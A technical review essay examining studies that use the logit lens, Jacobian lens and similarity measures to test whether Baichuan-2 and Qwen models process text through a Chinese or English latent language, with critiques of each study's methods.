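Wu and colleagues tested the prediction about translations on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese news sentences. They compared the 7B or 8B versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM. They added "This represents" after each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent after each Chinese sentence, then took the hidden state of the last token. The added words kept the models in the middle of a sentence, because the models tended to switch back to their dominant language once a sentence ended, which would have confounded the comparison.

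The similarity score for a pair at each layer was the cosine similarity between its two hidden states, minus the average similarity between sentences that did not match. In all four models, including Baichuan-2, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

The raw similarities exceeded 0.8, but most of that had nothing to do with meaning. Translations were at most about 0.25 more similar than unrelated sentences, so unrelated sentences must also have been quite similar to each other, probably in part because of the shared ending. Some of the gain may also come from matching text rather than meaning, because news sentences are full of figures and names, and a number such as 2008 looks the same in both languages. In a different experiment, on sentences and their logical structure, Wu and colleagues built mismatched pairs that contained the same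 words, but they didn't use such a control for the translations.

Even a perfect cosine similarity would not identify a latent language, because the cosine compares two hidden states with each other and doesn't involve the unembedding. Both states could be near English tokens, near Chinese tokens or far from both, as they seem to be in BLOOM. A model could also decode into Chinese at every layer while producing dissimilar hidden states for an English sentence and its translation. For Baichuan-2, the similarity test supports a shared space, and only the language probabilities suggest that Chinese anchors it.

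The same paper includes steering experiments that test whether a shared space affects a model's output, but the ones on text cover only the Llama models.

### Pictures as input

A photograph of a flower contains neither the word "flower" nor 花. If a language model's hidden states decode into one of these words while it processes the photograph, the word can't be a copy of the input. Pictures are an attractive way to look for a latent language for this reason, and because researchers can give exactly the same input to two models with different vocabularies.

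Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, used Llama-2 and Baichuan-2 to study why models that answer questions about pictures tend to do better on pictures from Western countries than on pictures from East Asia. They suspected that the cause was the mix of languages the underlying language model was trained on. To test this, they attached the same image encoder, CLIP, to the 7B chat versions of both models. CLIP turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a small trained component converts these into vectors that the language model can process like tokens.

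The two language models are reasonable to compare because both have 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, and their designs are otherwise close. They differ most in training text and vocabulary. Ananthram and colleagues describe Baichuan-2's training text as a balanced mix of English and Chinese, while Wu and colleagues call the model Chinese-dominant.

Joining an encoder to a language model requires further training on pictures with text. The English training set had 595,375 pictures with captions and 157,712 written instructions about pictures, and the Chinese set was a machine translation of it. Ananthram and colleagues trained English, Chinese and mixed versions of each model, and published word counts for the English and Chinese versions.

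For the counts, they used artworks that most English-speaking annotators had labeled with a positive emotion and most Chinese-speaking annotators with a negative one, or the other way round. They decoded the hidden states from every layer with the logit lens and kept only tokens with a probability above 40%, so each hidden state contributes at most two tokens and a noisy one contributes none. They then replaced each token with the most frequent Wikipedia word that contains it, because many of the tokens were fragments, and counted the English and Chinese words.

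| Layer | Llama-2, Chinese captions: English / Chinese | Baichuan-2, English captions: English / Chinese | Baichuan-2, Chinese captions: English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,743 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 | 6,798 / 0 | 111 / 0 | 33 / 0 |
| 20 | 25,341 / 0 | 1,641 / 21 | 983 / 14 |
| 21 | 27,854 / 5 | 5,782 / 120 | 4,811 / 237 |
| 22 | 42,098 / 0 | 13,039 / 80 | 8,514 / 1,155 |
| 24 | 44,809 / 0 | 26,892 / 19 | 11,361 / 4,925 |
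| 26 | 46,590 / 0 | 46,871 / 1 | 17,342 / 10,140 |
| 28 | 42,260 / 4 | 47,456 / 0 | 15,377 / 9,684 |
| 32 | 41,390 / 1 | 3​2,156 / 0 | 3,378 / 2,591 |
| 33 | 51,387 / 135 | 70,039 / 0 | 22,363 / 12,905 |

The published counts have 33 rows for models with 32 layers, presumably because the first row is the input to the first layer. The English version of Llama-2, not shown here, decoded almost entirely into English.

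Chinese words appeared in large numbers only when Baichuan-2 had also been trained on Chinese captions, making up 37% of the words at layer 26. Training Llama-2 on the same captions produced no Chinese words at that layer, so the choice of language model clearly matters too. Llama-2's small vocabulary may exaggerate the difference, because the model has to split many Chinese characters into bytes, which a word count would probably miss.

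English words outnumbered Chinese ones in every layer of Baichuan-2 that decoded into words, even when the captions were Chinese. This should not happen if Chinese is Baichuan-2's latent language in the way that English is Llama-2's.

The version with English captions is closer to Wu and colleagues' test on English text, because the captions give the model no reason to produce Chinese. In this version, Baichuan-2 produced at most 120 Chinese words in any layer, mostly between layers 20 and 24, and none by layer 27. The anchoring hypothesis predicts a brief Chinese stage like this before the output, and Llama-2 with English captions produced only 11 Chinese words at layer 21, against 44,263 English ones. But only 2% of Baichuan-2's words at layer 21 were Chinese, so any trace of Chinese as a latent language is faint.

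### Prompt language and caption language

The versions trained on English and Chinese captions might also have received prompts in different languages, and the prompt could then explain the Chinese words. Ananthram and colleagues don't say what prompt they used for decoding. Judging by the counts, the prompt seems to have made little difference.

At the position where a model is about to write an answer, the output of the last layer decodes into the answer's first token. The Chinese version of Llama-2 writes fluent Chinese, but its last row contains 51,387 English words and only 135 Chinese ones. Most of the counts must therefore come from the image positions, where the model isn't writing anything.

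The prompt can affect the hidden states at those positions only if it comes before the picture, since each hidden state in these models depends only on its own position and earlier ones. An example in the model card for the English version of Baichuan-2, Hugging Face's *mllava.baichuan2-en*, puts the picture before the request to describe it. If Ananthram and colleagues used the same order for decoding, the request could not have affected the picture's hidden states, whatever its language. The difference between the two versions of Baichuan-2 would then come from the captions.

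Prompt language seems to affect the answers. Ananthram and colleagues measured Western bias as a model's score on Western examples divided by its score on East Asian ones. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, switching from English to Chinese reduced this ratio from 1.45 to 1.17 for Baichuan-2 but hardly reduced it for Llama-2. However, the captions apparently changed along with the prompt, because the reported figures match the English-caption version with English prompts and the Chinese-caption version with Chinese prompts. The reduction therefore can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

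A fairly small amount of further training had a large effect on which words the lens returned. Ananthram and colleagues left Baichuan-2's original weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices alongside them (a method called LoRA). With this training, the Chinese share at layer 26 varied from almost nothing to 37%, depending on the captions. The counts come from two modified versions of Baichuan-2, so they don't directly measure the model that Baichuan Inc. trained.

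### Why text and pictures give different answers

The source of the English in the Chinese-caption version is unclear. It might come from Baichuan-2 itself, which would mean that English is one of the model's latent languages. It might also come from the image encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with largely English text. CLIP's vectors may therefore already be arranged to suit English words better.

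The counting method probably favours English as well. A fragment such as "er" occurs in German, Dutch, French and program code, but it counts as English once a researcher replaces it with a common English word that contains it. The 40% threshold, meanwhile, can undercount Chinese, because Baichuan-2's vocabulary has room for several overlapping Chinese tokens with nearly the same meaning. If the lens gave 30% each to two Chinese words for "flower", Chinese would have at least 60% of the probability, but neither word would count.

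The two studies may also be describing different layers. In both versions of Baichuan-2, almost no token passes the threshold before layer 16. Those early layers make up half of the model and much of the range where Wu and colleagues found Chinese. Their measure has no threshold, so it still returns a language when the probability is spread thinly over thousands of tokens. The low counts come from images rather than text, but they make it more likely that the lens output in those layers is close to noise and that the vocabulary contributes to the Chinese result.

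A layer may represent the picture even when the logit lens decodes no words from it. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that the logit lens detects a match between images and text only in the unembedding space. The paper instead uses sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a hidden state down into features. It also keeps both the image encoder and the language model frozen. Freezing the language model would have avoided the problem with the captions in Baichuan-2, because only the component between the encoder and the model would have learned from them.

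The picture study contains some evidence about meaning, which the language probabilities lack. The annotators had explained their choice of emotion in writing, and Ananthram and colleagues used a multilingual model, XLM-R, to measure how similar the decoded words were to the English and the Chinese explanations. They then divided the similarity to the English explanations by the similarity to the Chinese ones. At layer 26 the ratio was 1.36 and 1.32 for the two versions of Llama-2, and 1.21 and 1.23 for the two versions of Baichuan-2. All four ratios are above 1, so the words from both models were closer to the English explanations. But the words from Baichuan-2 were relatively closer to the Chinese explanations than those from Llama-2, even in the English-caption version, where practically all of them were English. So a model may carry associations from Chinese text without decoding into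 Chinese.

Both studies used the 7B version of Baichuan-2. Wu and colleagues found that size made little difference in the Llama models, but nobody appears to have checked this for Baichuan-2, which also has a 13B version. A more useful next step would be to apply Wu and colleagues' language probability, with a baseline for noise, to the hidden states from the picture study by Ananthram and colleagues, who have released their models and code. If Chinese led without the 40% threshold, the two studies would disagree mostly because they count differently. If English still led, the latent language of Baichuan-2 would seem to depend on the kind of input.

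## Word and answer readings in Qwen

Four studies have used the logit lens to look for a latent language in Qwen, and their results differ. The study of Qwen1.5 reports no English in the intermediate layers. For Qwen2.5, one study labels English as the latent language in nearly every setting, while another finds English in a small model but not in two larger ones. The most recent study, on Qwen3, finds English along with many Chinese tokens.

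None of the four studies establishes Chinese as Qwen's latent language. The case for English is also weaker than the number of English results suggests, because most of the prompts contained some English and the study with the most English labels used a measure that can identify the wrong language.

### Qwen1.5

*Getting More from Less* mainly studies whether a little translation training improves a model in many languages at once. Its claim about latent language comes from a side experiment in which models read Amazon product reviews and answered "positive" or "negative" in the language of the review. Because only two answers were possible, Zhang and colleagues knew which words to look for. At each layer, they tracked the correct answer in the review's language and in English, along with the combined probability of the positive and negative answers in each language.

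The task can reveal an English stage, as it did in Mistral-7B. When that model judged reviews in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the English answer became probable in its middle layers before the answer in the review's language did. For Qwen1.5, Zhang and colleagues state in a single sentence that they found no English. The supporting plot is in an appendix and covers only the 1.8B model, which has 24 layers. They also worked with the 4B and 14B versions but published no lens readings for them, so the finding covers only one small model on one task.

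The plot covers reviews in English, Chinese and Japanese, but it could not have revealed Chinese as a latent language. The researchers tracked only English words for the English reviews, and only Japanese and English words for the Japanese reviews. For the Chinese reviews, Chinese was already the language of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that no intermediate output preceded the final answer. They suspect that the logit lens works poorly on models that aren't English-centric, as seems to be the case for BLOOM. They therefore also used principal component analysis, which compresses each hidden state into the one or two numbers that capture most of the variation. With one number per review, the correlations between languages ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 at layer 12 and from -0.04 to 0.75 at layer 18.

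This suggests that Qwen1.5 handles different languages similarly halfway through and separates them later, which would fit a shared space. But length could explain part of the correlation, because a long review is long in every language. The published correlations also leave out Chinese.

### Qwen2.5 with distractor text

In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) asked whether models answer more accurately when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, LLM-jp-3 and Google's Gemma 3, which they chose as models trained primarily on Chinese, Japanese and English respectively.

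GPT-4o wrote the questions, 2,000 for each task and language combination. Some required translating a word between English and either Chinese or Japanese. Others were short questions in one of the three languages about geography and culture, such as what the capital of China is. Every answer was a single token, and four worked examples came before each question.

To disturb the latent language, the researchers put a long distractor text before the rest of the input. It described the United States, China or Japan in that country's language and told the model to behave like someone from there. The text took up 20% to 100% of the input limit, or roughly 6,600 to 32,600 tokens for Qwen. The researchers then decoded the second half of the intermediate layers and used langid.py, a language identification program, to sort the tokens into English, Chinese and Japanese.

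On the geography and culture questions, 33 of Qwen's 35 labels were English. The two exceptions were both for Chinese questions after Chinese distractor text:

| Model | Distractor text | Label at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | English | English in all five | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chinese | English, English, Chinese, Chinese, English | 0% to 1% |
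| Gemma 3 1B | English | English in all five | 0% to 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Chinese | Chinese in all five | 0% to 1% |

Finding English in Qwen's layers when the model is given a Chinese text followed by a Chinese question would be good evidence that English is its latent language, if the labels can be trusted.

### The consistency score

The labels come from what Ozaki and colleagues call the Latent Language Consistency Score. For each language $v$, they calculate

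$$\mathrm{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{\ell} (P_{\ell,v} + P_{\ell+1,v})\, KL_{\ell}\; \mathbb{1}[v^*_{\ell+1} \neq v]}{\sum_{\ell} (P_{\ell,v} + P_{\ell+1,v})\; \mathbb{1}[v^*_{\ell+1} \neq v]}$$

$P_{\ell,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $\ell$, and $v^*_{\ell+1}$ is the leading language at the next layer. $KL_\ell$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions decoded from the two layers, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

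For each of the three languages, the calculation averages the divergence over the steps from one layer to the next, excluding steps that arrive at a layer where that language is the most probable. It gives more weight to steps where the language was more probable. The lowest of the three averages is the consistency score, and its language becomes the label.

Ozaki and colleagues describe the score as measuring the disruption when a model switches from one preferred language to another. But the formula selects steps only by which language leads afterward, regardless of whether the language being scored led before. The average for a language that never leads therefore includes every step, even those with little disruption.

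An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Layer | English | Chinese | Japanese | Leading language | Divergence to next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Chinese | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Chinese | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Chinese | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | English | |

English keeps the first two steps, Chinese keeps only the last, and Japanese keeps all three:

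$$\mathrm{Score}(\text{English}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 + 0.4} = 0.1$$

$$\mathrm{Score}(\text{Chinese}) = \frac{1.0 \times 0.4}{1.0} = 0.4$$

$$\mathrm{Score}(\text{Japanese}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2} = 0.2$$

The label is English, although Chinese leads in three of the four layers and is twice as probable on average. Even Japanese, which never exceeds 10%, scores better than Chinese.

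I chose these numbers to make the problem visible, but it could easily arise in practice.

A latent language typically leads in the middle layers and gives way to the target language near the end, as English does in Llama-2. When it loses the lead, probability moves from its tokens to others, so the divergence at that step is likely to be high. The latent language's score consists only of such steps, so it can penalise the pattern it is meant to detect. How much this affected Qwen's results depends on whether the switch fell within the analysed layers.

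If one language leads in every layer, no steps are left and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Ozaki and colleagues don't explain how they handled this case. In translation with 20% distractor text, Qwen's label was English with a score of 0.00 in all twelve settings. These scores would make sense if their program counted the undefined value as zero, and English may then have led in every layer. But a language with no measured probability would also produce zero divided by zero, so the scores don't show whether English led.

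The published tables give only the winning score, so readers can't tell a narrow win from a clear one. On Chinese questions with Chinese distractor text, Qwen's label changed twice while the winning score stayed between 0.09 and 0.10, so English and Chinese may have been almost tied.

### Problems with the English labels

Qwen answered between 25% and 33% of the English questions correctly but almost none of the Chinese ones. It could read Chinese, since it got more than half of the translations from Chinese into English right. It almost always failed when the answer had to be in Chinese, including in translation from English, where it scored 2% at most.

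One possible reason is that Qwen answered in English. In the example prompt that Ozaki and colleagues published, three of the four worked answers are English ("democracy", "spring" and "Tokyo"), and every question ends with the English word "answer". If Qwen replied "Beijing" where the expected answer was 北京, the reply would count as wrong, and the English in its layers would be the answer it was about to give. The researchers don't report Qwen's wrong answers, so this is a guess.

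Sorting single tokens by language is also unreliable, because language identification programs work best on longer texts. Ozaki and colleagues left out translation between Chinese and Japanese because the two share characters, but the program still had to distinguish them in every other task. On Japanese questions with Japanese distractor text, Gemma 3 was labeled Chinese in four of five settings, most likely because the program misidentified Japanese tokens as Chinese.

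The Gemma 3 results also raise doubts about the Chinese questions. After Chinese distractor text, Gemma's label was Chinese in all five settings, and Qwen's in two. The labels probably partly follow the text in the prompt. Taken literally, they would mean that Gemma, selected for its English training, is more Chinese than Qwen, selected for its Chinese training.

Most labels for a larger Qwen model were Chinese rather than English. Ozaki and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with distractor text of up to 60% of the limit. Chinese was the label in 24 of 36 translation settings and in four of six settings with Chinese questions. They say the larger models show performance trends similar to those of the smaller ones. That is fair for accuracy, but most of the translation labels changed from English to Chinese.

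Some of the 3B labels are hard to interpret. When the model translated from Japanese into English, the label was Chinese at all three lengths after English distractor text, and English at all three after Chinese distractor text. The model translated at least 83% of the words correctly in both cases, so failure on the task can't explain these labels. The scoring method might explain them, because a language that leads more often can still have a worse average. The study is therefore weak evidence for English in the 1.5B model and equally weak evidence for Chinese in the 3B model.

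### Answer options in two languages

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, avoided language identification by comparing known phrases. They used multiple-choice questions from three tests: Belebele (reading comprehension, 122 languages), mMMLU (general knowledge, 15 languages) and mHellaSwag (common sense, 10 languages). For each question, they measured how probable the answer options were in the language of the prompt and in English translation.

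They did this at every fourth layer of the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. An option usually has several tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, so they multiplied the lens probabilities of its tokens,

$$p_\ell(w \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\ell(w_i \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

and adjusted the result for length. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions. A positive value means that the layer favours the prompt's language, and a negative value means that it favours English.

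In the 3B model, the early and last layers favoured the prompt's language, while the middle layers favoured English. In the 7B and 32B models, the intermediate layers tended to favour the prompt's language. In Gemma 2, the middle layers likewise favoured English in the 2B and 9B models but not in the 27B model. Lim and colleagues conclude that small models work in a shared space close to English, while larger ones work more in separate spaces for individual languages.

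The prompts complicate this conclusion because they list the options in the prompt's language but not in English, so a model can make the text in the prompt's language more probable by copying it. If larger models copy better, they would seem to favor the prompt's language more than smaller models do, even if their latent language were the same. The instruction is in English and asks for the letter of the correct option, so the model isn't about to write the option's text in either language.

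Multiplying token probabilities also complicates the measurement. When the lens predicts the second token of an English option, the first is already in the input, so from then on the measurement partly reflects how well a layer continues an English phrase. Zhong and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of several tokens, but for single words, where there is less to continue.

Most importantly, the comparison can't show whether Qwen's middle layers decode into Chinese when the question is in another language. For a Swahili question, the ratio compares only Swahili with English. For questions in Chinese, it does compare Chinese with English, but the published curves average these results with those for all the other languages. This may be why the 3B results don't contradict those of Ozaki and colleagues, since English can be more probable than the prompt's language while Chinese is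 more probable than both.

Lim and colleagues also found that the 3B model was more accurate in languages where its layers leaned more towards English. The correlation between accuracy and the log ratio was -0.6 on mMMLU and -0.9 on mHellaSwag. They take this as a sign that the shared space helps the model transfer knowledge. But the amount of training text could explain the correlation, since a model is likely to be more accurate in a language it has seen more of and to represent that language more like English.

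### Similarity to English in reasoning models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about English in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They studied three models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 on the output of its reasoning model R1, and they propose that these models reason along an "English-centered" pathway. They gave the models math problems in eleven languages and required them to write out their reasoning in the language of the problem.

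Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer at each layer. The answer was always a number, written the same way in every language, so the results don't identify a language. The similar curves across languages suggest that the models reach the number in a similar way, but they don't show whether the words around it would be English or Chinese.

The claim about English is based on cosine similarity. At several points in the reasoning, the researchers compared the hidden state for each language with the one for the English version of the same problem. The hidden states were closer to English for German, Chinese and other languages with a lot of training text than for Swahili or Telugu. For the languages with a lot of training text, the similarity was almost as high on problems that the model got wrong, so it doesn't simply come from reaching the same answer.

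But Liu and colleagues used only English as a reference in this way. They also averaged each language's similarity to the remaining languages, which mixes Chinese with the rest. If English and Chinese are close together, a language near one will also be near the other. To show that English is the centre, they would have to repeat the comparison with Chinese as the reference and find lower similarities.

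Their accuracy results give some reason to try it. They cut the written reasoning short at different points, had the models answer immediately, and averaged the accuracy over all cut-offs. On the easier problems, the 7B model scored 0.53 in Chinese and 0.52 in English, and the 14B model scored 0.62 and 0.59. Only the 32B model did better in English, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.70 in Chinese.

### Qwen3 and two Japanese models built on it

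In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai of the Japanese company CyberAgent set out to make a model that reasons in Japanese. He used the logit lens to compare Qwen3-8B and two models derived from it. Qwen3-Swallow is Qwen3-8B with further training on a large amount of Japanese text. Jinnai made the other, CAT-Thinking, by training Qwen3-Swallow to write its reasoning in Japanese, partly with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for doing so.

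The tasks were science questions in English and Japanese, competition mathematics, and programming. Jinnai used 50 prompts for each, except mathematics, which had 30. He read all layers at the position just before the first token of the model's reasoning, and sorted the five most probable tokens into English and non-English.

On the English science questions, Qwen3 moved to English at an earlier layer than Qwen3-Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Those two had similar curves until the last few layers, where Qwen3-Swallow moved to English tokens and CAT-Thinking moved to non-English ones. Jinnai looked through the tokens by hand and saw many Chinese ones in Qwen3 and Qwen3-Swallow, while those in CAT-Thinking seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on.

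The choice of position probably affects the English result. In Jinnai's published example, Qwen3 begins its reasoning with "Okay, let's try to figure out". If it usually begins this way, the lens mainly measures how early Qwen3 predicts a stock English opening, which has little to do with the language in which it represents the content of the question.

The Chinese tokens are more interesting because the published example is an English question and Qwen3 reasons about such questions in English, so Chinese is neither the input nor the target language. But the evidence is informal. Jinnai gives no count, and some of the Chinese may reflect the vocabulary, as with Baichuan-2. It would help to know whether the Chinese tokens were related to the question.

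### Possible reasons for the English

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect how much English appears:

| Model | Task | English in the prompt | Instruction or reasoning training | Languages compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Judging reviews | Apparently little, except in English reviews | No | English and the answer's language | No English |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Translation, short questions | Worked examples, some questions and distractor texts | Yes | English, Chinese, Japanese | Nearly always English |
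| Qwen2.5-3B | Translation, short questions | Same | Yes | English, Chinese, Japanese | Chinese in most translation settings |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multiple choice | Instruction | Yes | English and the prompt's language | English |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Multiple choice | Instruction | Yes | English and the prompt's language | Mostly the prompt's language |
| Qwen3-8B | Start of reasoning | Most tasks | Yes | English and non-English | English, with many Chinese tokens |

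The simplest explanation is that Qwen learned from more English than the label "Chinese-dominant" implies, as Takase and Honda's estimates suggest. If so, English should appear even when a model translates from French into Russian, and in the pretrained model as well as in later versions. The multiple-choice results for the 3B model fit this explanation, since English beat the prompt's language on average across many languages. The Chinese labels for the same model fit badly, although they come from an unreliable score. Qwen1.5 doesn't fit either, but Takase and Honda did not estimate its training mix, which may have contained more Chinese.

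None of these experiments tracked both English and Chinese words during a task such as translating French to Russian. Without such an experiment, the effect of the training text is difficult to separate from that of the prompts.

If English in the prompts causes the English readings, they should fade once the instructions, examples and answers are all in another language. The comparison across studies fits this explanation, because the experiment with the least English in its prompts found no English readings. The 1.5B model's labels on Chinese questions fit it too, since two of them became Chinese when the distractor text did. But the 3B model's labels on translation between English and Japanese moved in the opposite direction. The prompts also can't explain why the larger models in the multiple-choice experiment showed less English, because all sizes received the same English instruction.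 Translating that instruction would be an easy way to test its effect.

Errors in sorting tokens could account for some of the English labels in the distractor experiment. Tracking particular words or phrases should avoid these errors. Lim and colleagues tracked particular phrases and still found English in the 3B model, so these errors can't be the whole explanation.

Model size is a better-supported explanation. Within Qwen2.5, English became less prominent from 3B to 7B and 32B in one study and from 1.5B to 3B in the other. But small size alone does not seem to be enough to produce English, because Qwen1.5-1.8B did not show it. Wu and colleagues also found that size made little difference in Llama models. Size may matter only in combination with another factor, such as how much text in each language a small model was trained on.

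Finally, the English may come from training after pretraining, which often uses English examples and could shift the middle layers towards English. If so, pretrained models should show less English than their instruction-tuned versions. The only model in the table without such training is the only one that shows no English, but it also differs from the others in generation and task.

Jinnai's work gives some evidence of how deeply later training affects a model. He first tried to teach Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese through reinforcement learning. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese, the same number as after 4,000 steps. Qwen3-Swallow, which had further pretraining in Japanese, needed only a few hundred steps to reason in Japanese every time, even though it had also been trained to reason in English. The further pretraining seems to explain the difference,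 which suggests that a learned tendency to reason in English is not the only obstacle.

The reinforcement learning also seems to have changed the last layers much more than the middle ones. Between Qwen3-Swallow and CAT-Thinking, the average preference for non-English tokens rose by 0.34 to 0.57 in the last six layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle layers it changed by at most 0.10, and it fell on two of the four tasks. If instruction training works the same way, it probably added little English to Qwen's middle layers. But the measure counts Chinese and Japanese together, so it would miss a shift from one to the other, and the tokens Jinnai inspected by hand suggest such a shift took place.

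## Chinese tokens noticed in studies of other questions

Researchers working on other questions have come across Chinese words in Qwen's hidden states. In most cases the model was processing English, so the words can't have been copied from the prompt. But the researchers mostly published the tokens that interested them, so we can't tell from their examples how often Chinese occurs.

### How the J-lens works

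The logit lens decodes a middle-layer hidden state as if it were the final one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens to find words that a model is ready to output, even if it never does.

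Suppose the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ changes very slightly. The final hidden states at $t$ and at later positions then change too. For small changes the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

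The lens then decodes the transformed hidden state:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The two lenses can return different tokens for the same hidden state. A middle layer may store the concept of a flower in a different direction from the one the unembedding maps to "flower", and $J_\ell$ can correct for this difference. The average also includes effects on later positions, so a word can score highly because the model might use it later, whereas the logit lens is geared to the next token.

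Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens finds readable words in layers where the logit lens returns noise, though not in roughly the first third of the model. The J-lens is still an approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that it averages many Jacobians, each accurate only near the hidden state at which it is computed.

### The same hidden state in two languages

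The averaging is a problem for research on latent languages because the language of the prompts can affect the language of the result. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, built one J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B from 100 English web texts and another from 100 Chinese ones. They gave the model a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK and applied both lenses to the same hidden state at layer 26. The English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦 ("London").

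An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows how this can happen. Let the unembedding row for "London" be $(1, 0)$ and the row for 伦敦 be $(0, 1)$, and let the hidden state be $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. In English text, a change towards the concept of London mostly makes "London" more likely, while in Chinese text it mostly makes 伦敦 more likely. The two averages might then be

$$J_{\text{English}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Chinese}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

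The English matrix turns $h$ into $(0.96, 0.22)$, so "London" wins. The Chinese matrix turns it into $(0.22, 0.96)$, so 伦敦 wins.

Across 80 prompts and four layers of Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token in 51% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer. On 39 of the prompts, the most common script across the layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This split occurred less often when He and colleagues used 300 texts per language.

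Qwen had only one lens per language, so some of the disagreement could come from the choice of texts. That effect was small in Ministral-3-8B, a model from the French company Mistral. Two lenses built from different texts in the same language disagreed on 1% to 10% of prompts, compared with 64% to 100% for an English and a Chinese lens.

A J-lens reading alone therefore can't establish a model's latent language. He et al. apply this criticism to Gurnee et al., who decoded English tokens from a Chinese prompt and concluded that the model was computing in English. The logit lens avoids this particular problem because it isn't fitted on any texts.

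### Tokens that describe the task

In July 2026, researchers applied the J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B to look for what they call meta-tokens, decoded tokens that reveal how a model is processing a text. They built the lens from 25 short passages, mainly from the Pile. The Pile is largely English, so the lens probably favoured English, which makes the Chinese they found more notable.

When Qwen read an ambiguous English line such as "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line", the lens returned 什么意思 ("what does this mean") and 这句话 ("this sentence") shortly before words such as "poem" and "song". The Chinese tokens mostly disappeared when the group put "A poem:" in front of the line, as one would expect if they were connected with identifying the type of text.

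On open-ended questions, such as where John went to get more pencils, the lens often returned 大概率 ("most likely"), and Qwen tended to offer several possible answers. The group also lists tokens it has tested less thoroughly, including 追问 ("to press with further questions"), which appeared when a user kept following up on an earlier request, and 反问 ("to ask a question in return"), which appeared with rhetorical questions.

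Some evidence suggests that the tokens for ambiguity affect the model's answers. Qwen recognised puns and other wordplay less often when the group pushed its hidden states away from the directions of these tokens. Pushing them away from the direction of a random token had little effect. But removing the ambiguity directions generally changed nothing, which the group attributes to the J-lens finding them only approximately.

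The group says the Chinese tokens appear because they carry more information per character. The J-lens can only return single tokens, so it can identify more complex concepts in a model whose vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for them. Not all the meta-tokens were Chinese. On questions about the lowest common multiple of two numbers, the lens returned "gcd" (greatest common divisor), which is used in one common way of calculating the answer.

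The group found "gcd" and 大概率 through an automated search, whose design makes it hard to judge how common Chinese tokens are. The search counted a token as present in a text if it ranked among the top 20 at any position in any layer from about 20 to 62. A text of 100 tokens has around 4,300 combinations of position and layer, so a token had many chances to be counted.

The search then removed tokens that were predictable from the text, partly by checking for shared words. A Chinese token shares no words with an English text, so this check probably removed more English tokens than Chinese ones. Most of the common candidates were predictable, and only a handful of interesting tokens remained after all the filters.

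### The opening of a Dickens novel

The study by He and colleagues also contains a case that doesn't depend on a J-lens. They mainly wanted to explain why a lens gives a token a high score. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix to represent each token's row as a combination of features shared with other tokens. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to a token's score.

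To illustrate the method, they applied the ordinary logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B on the input "It was the best of times, it was", the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. At the second "it", the top token in layer 18 was 最差 ("worst"). Dickens continues with "the worst of times", so the token seems to be an early prediction of the word three places ahead. The corresponding display for Ministral-3-8B shows the English word "worst".

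Similar features contributed to the scores of the two words. In both models, one group of features was for superlatives and another was for "bad". The Chinese word 最差 combines the same two meanings, since 最 marks a superlative and 差 means "bad". This explains why 最差 scored high, but not why it outranked "worst" in Qwen.

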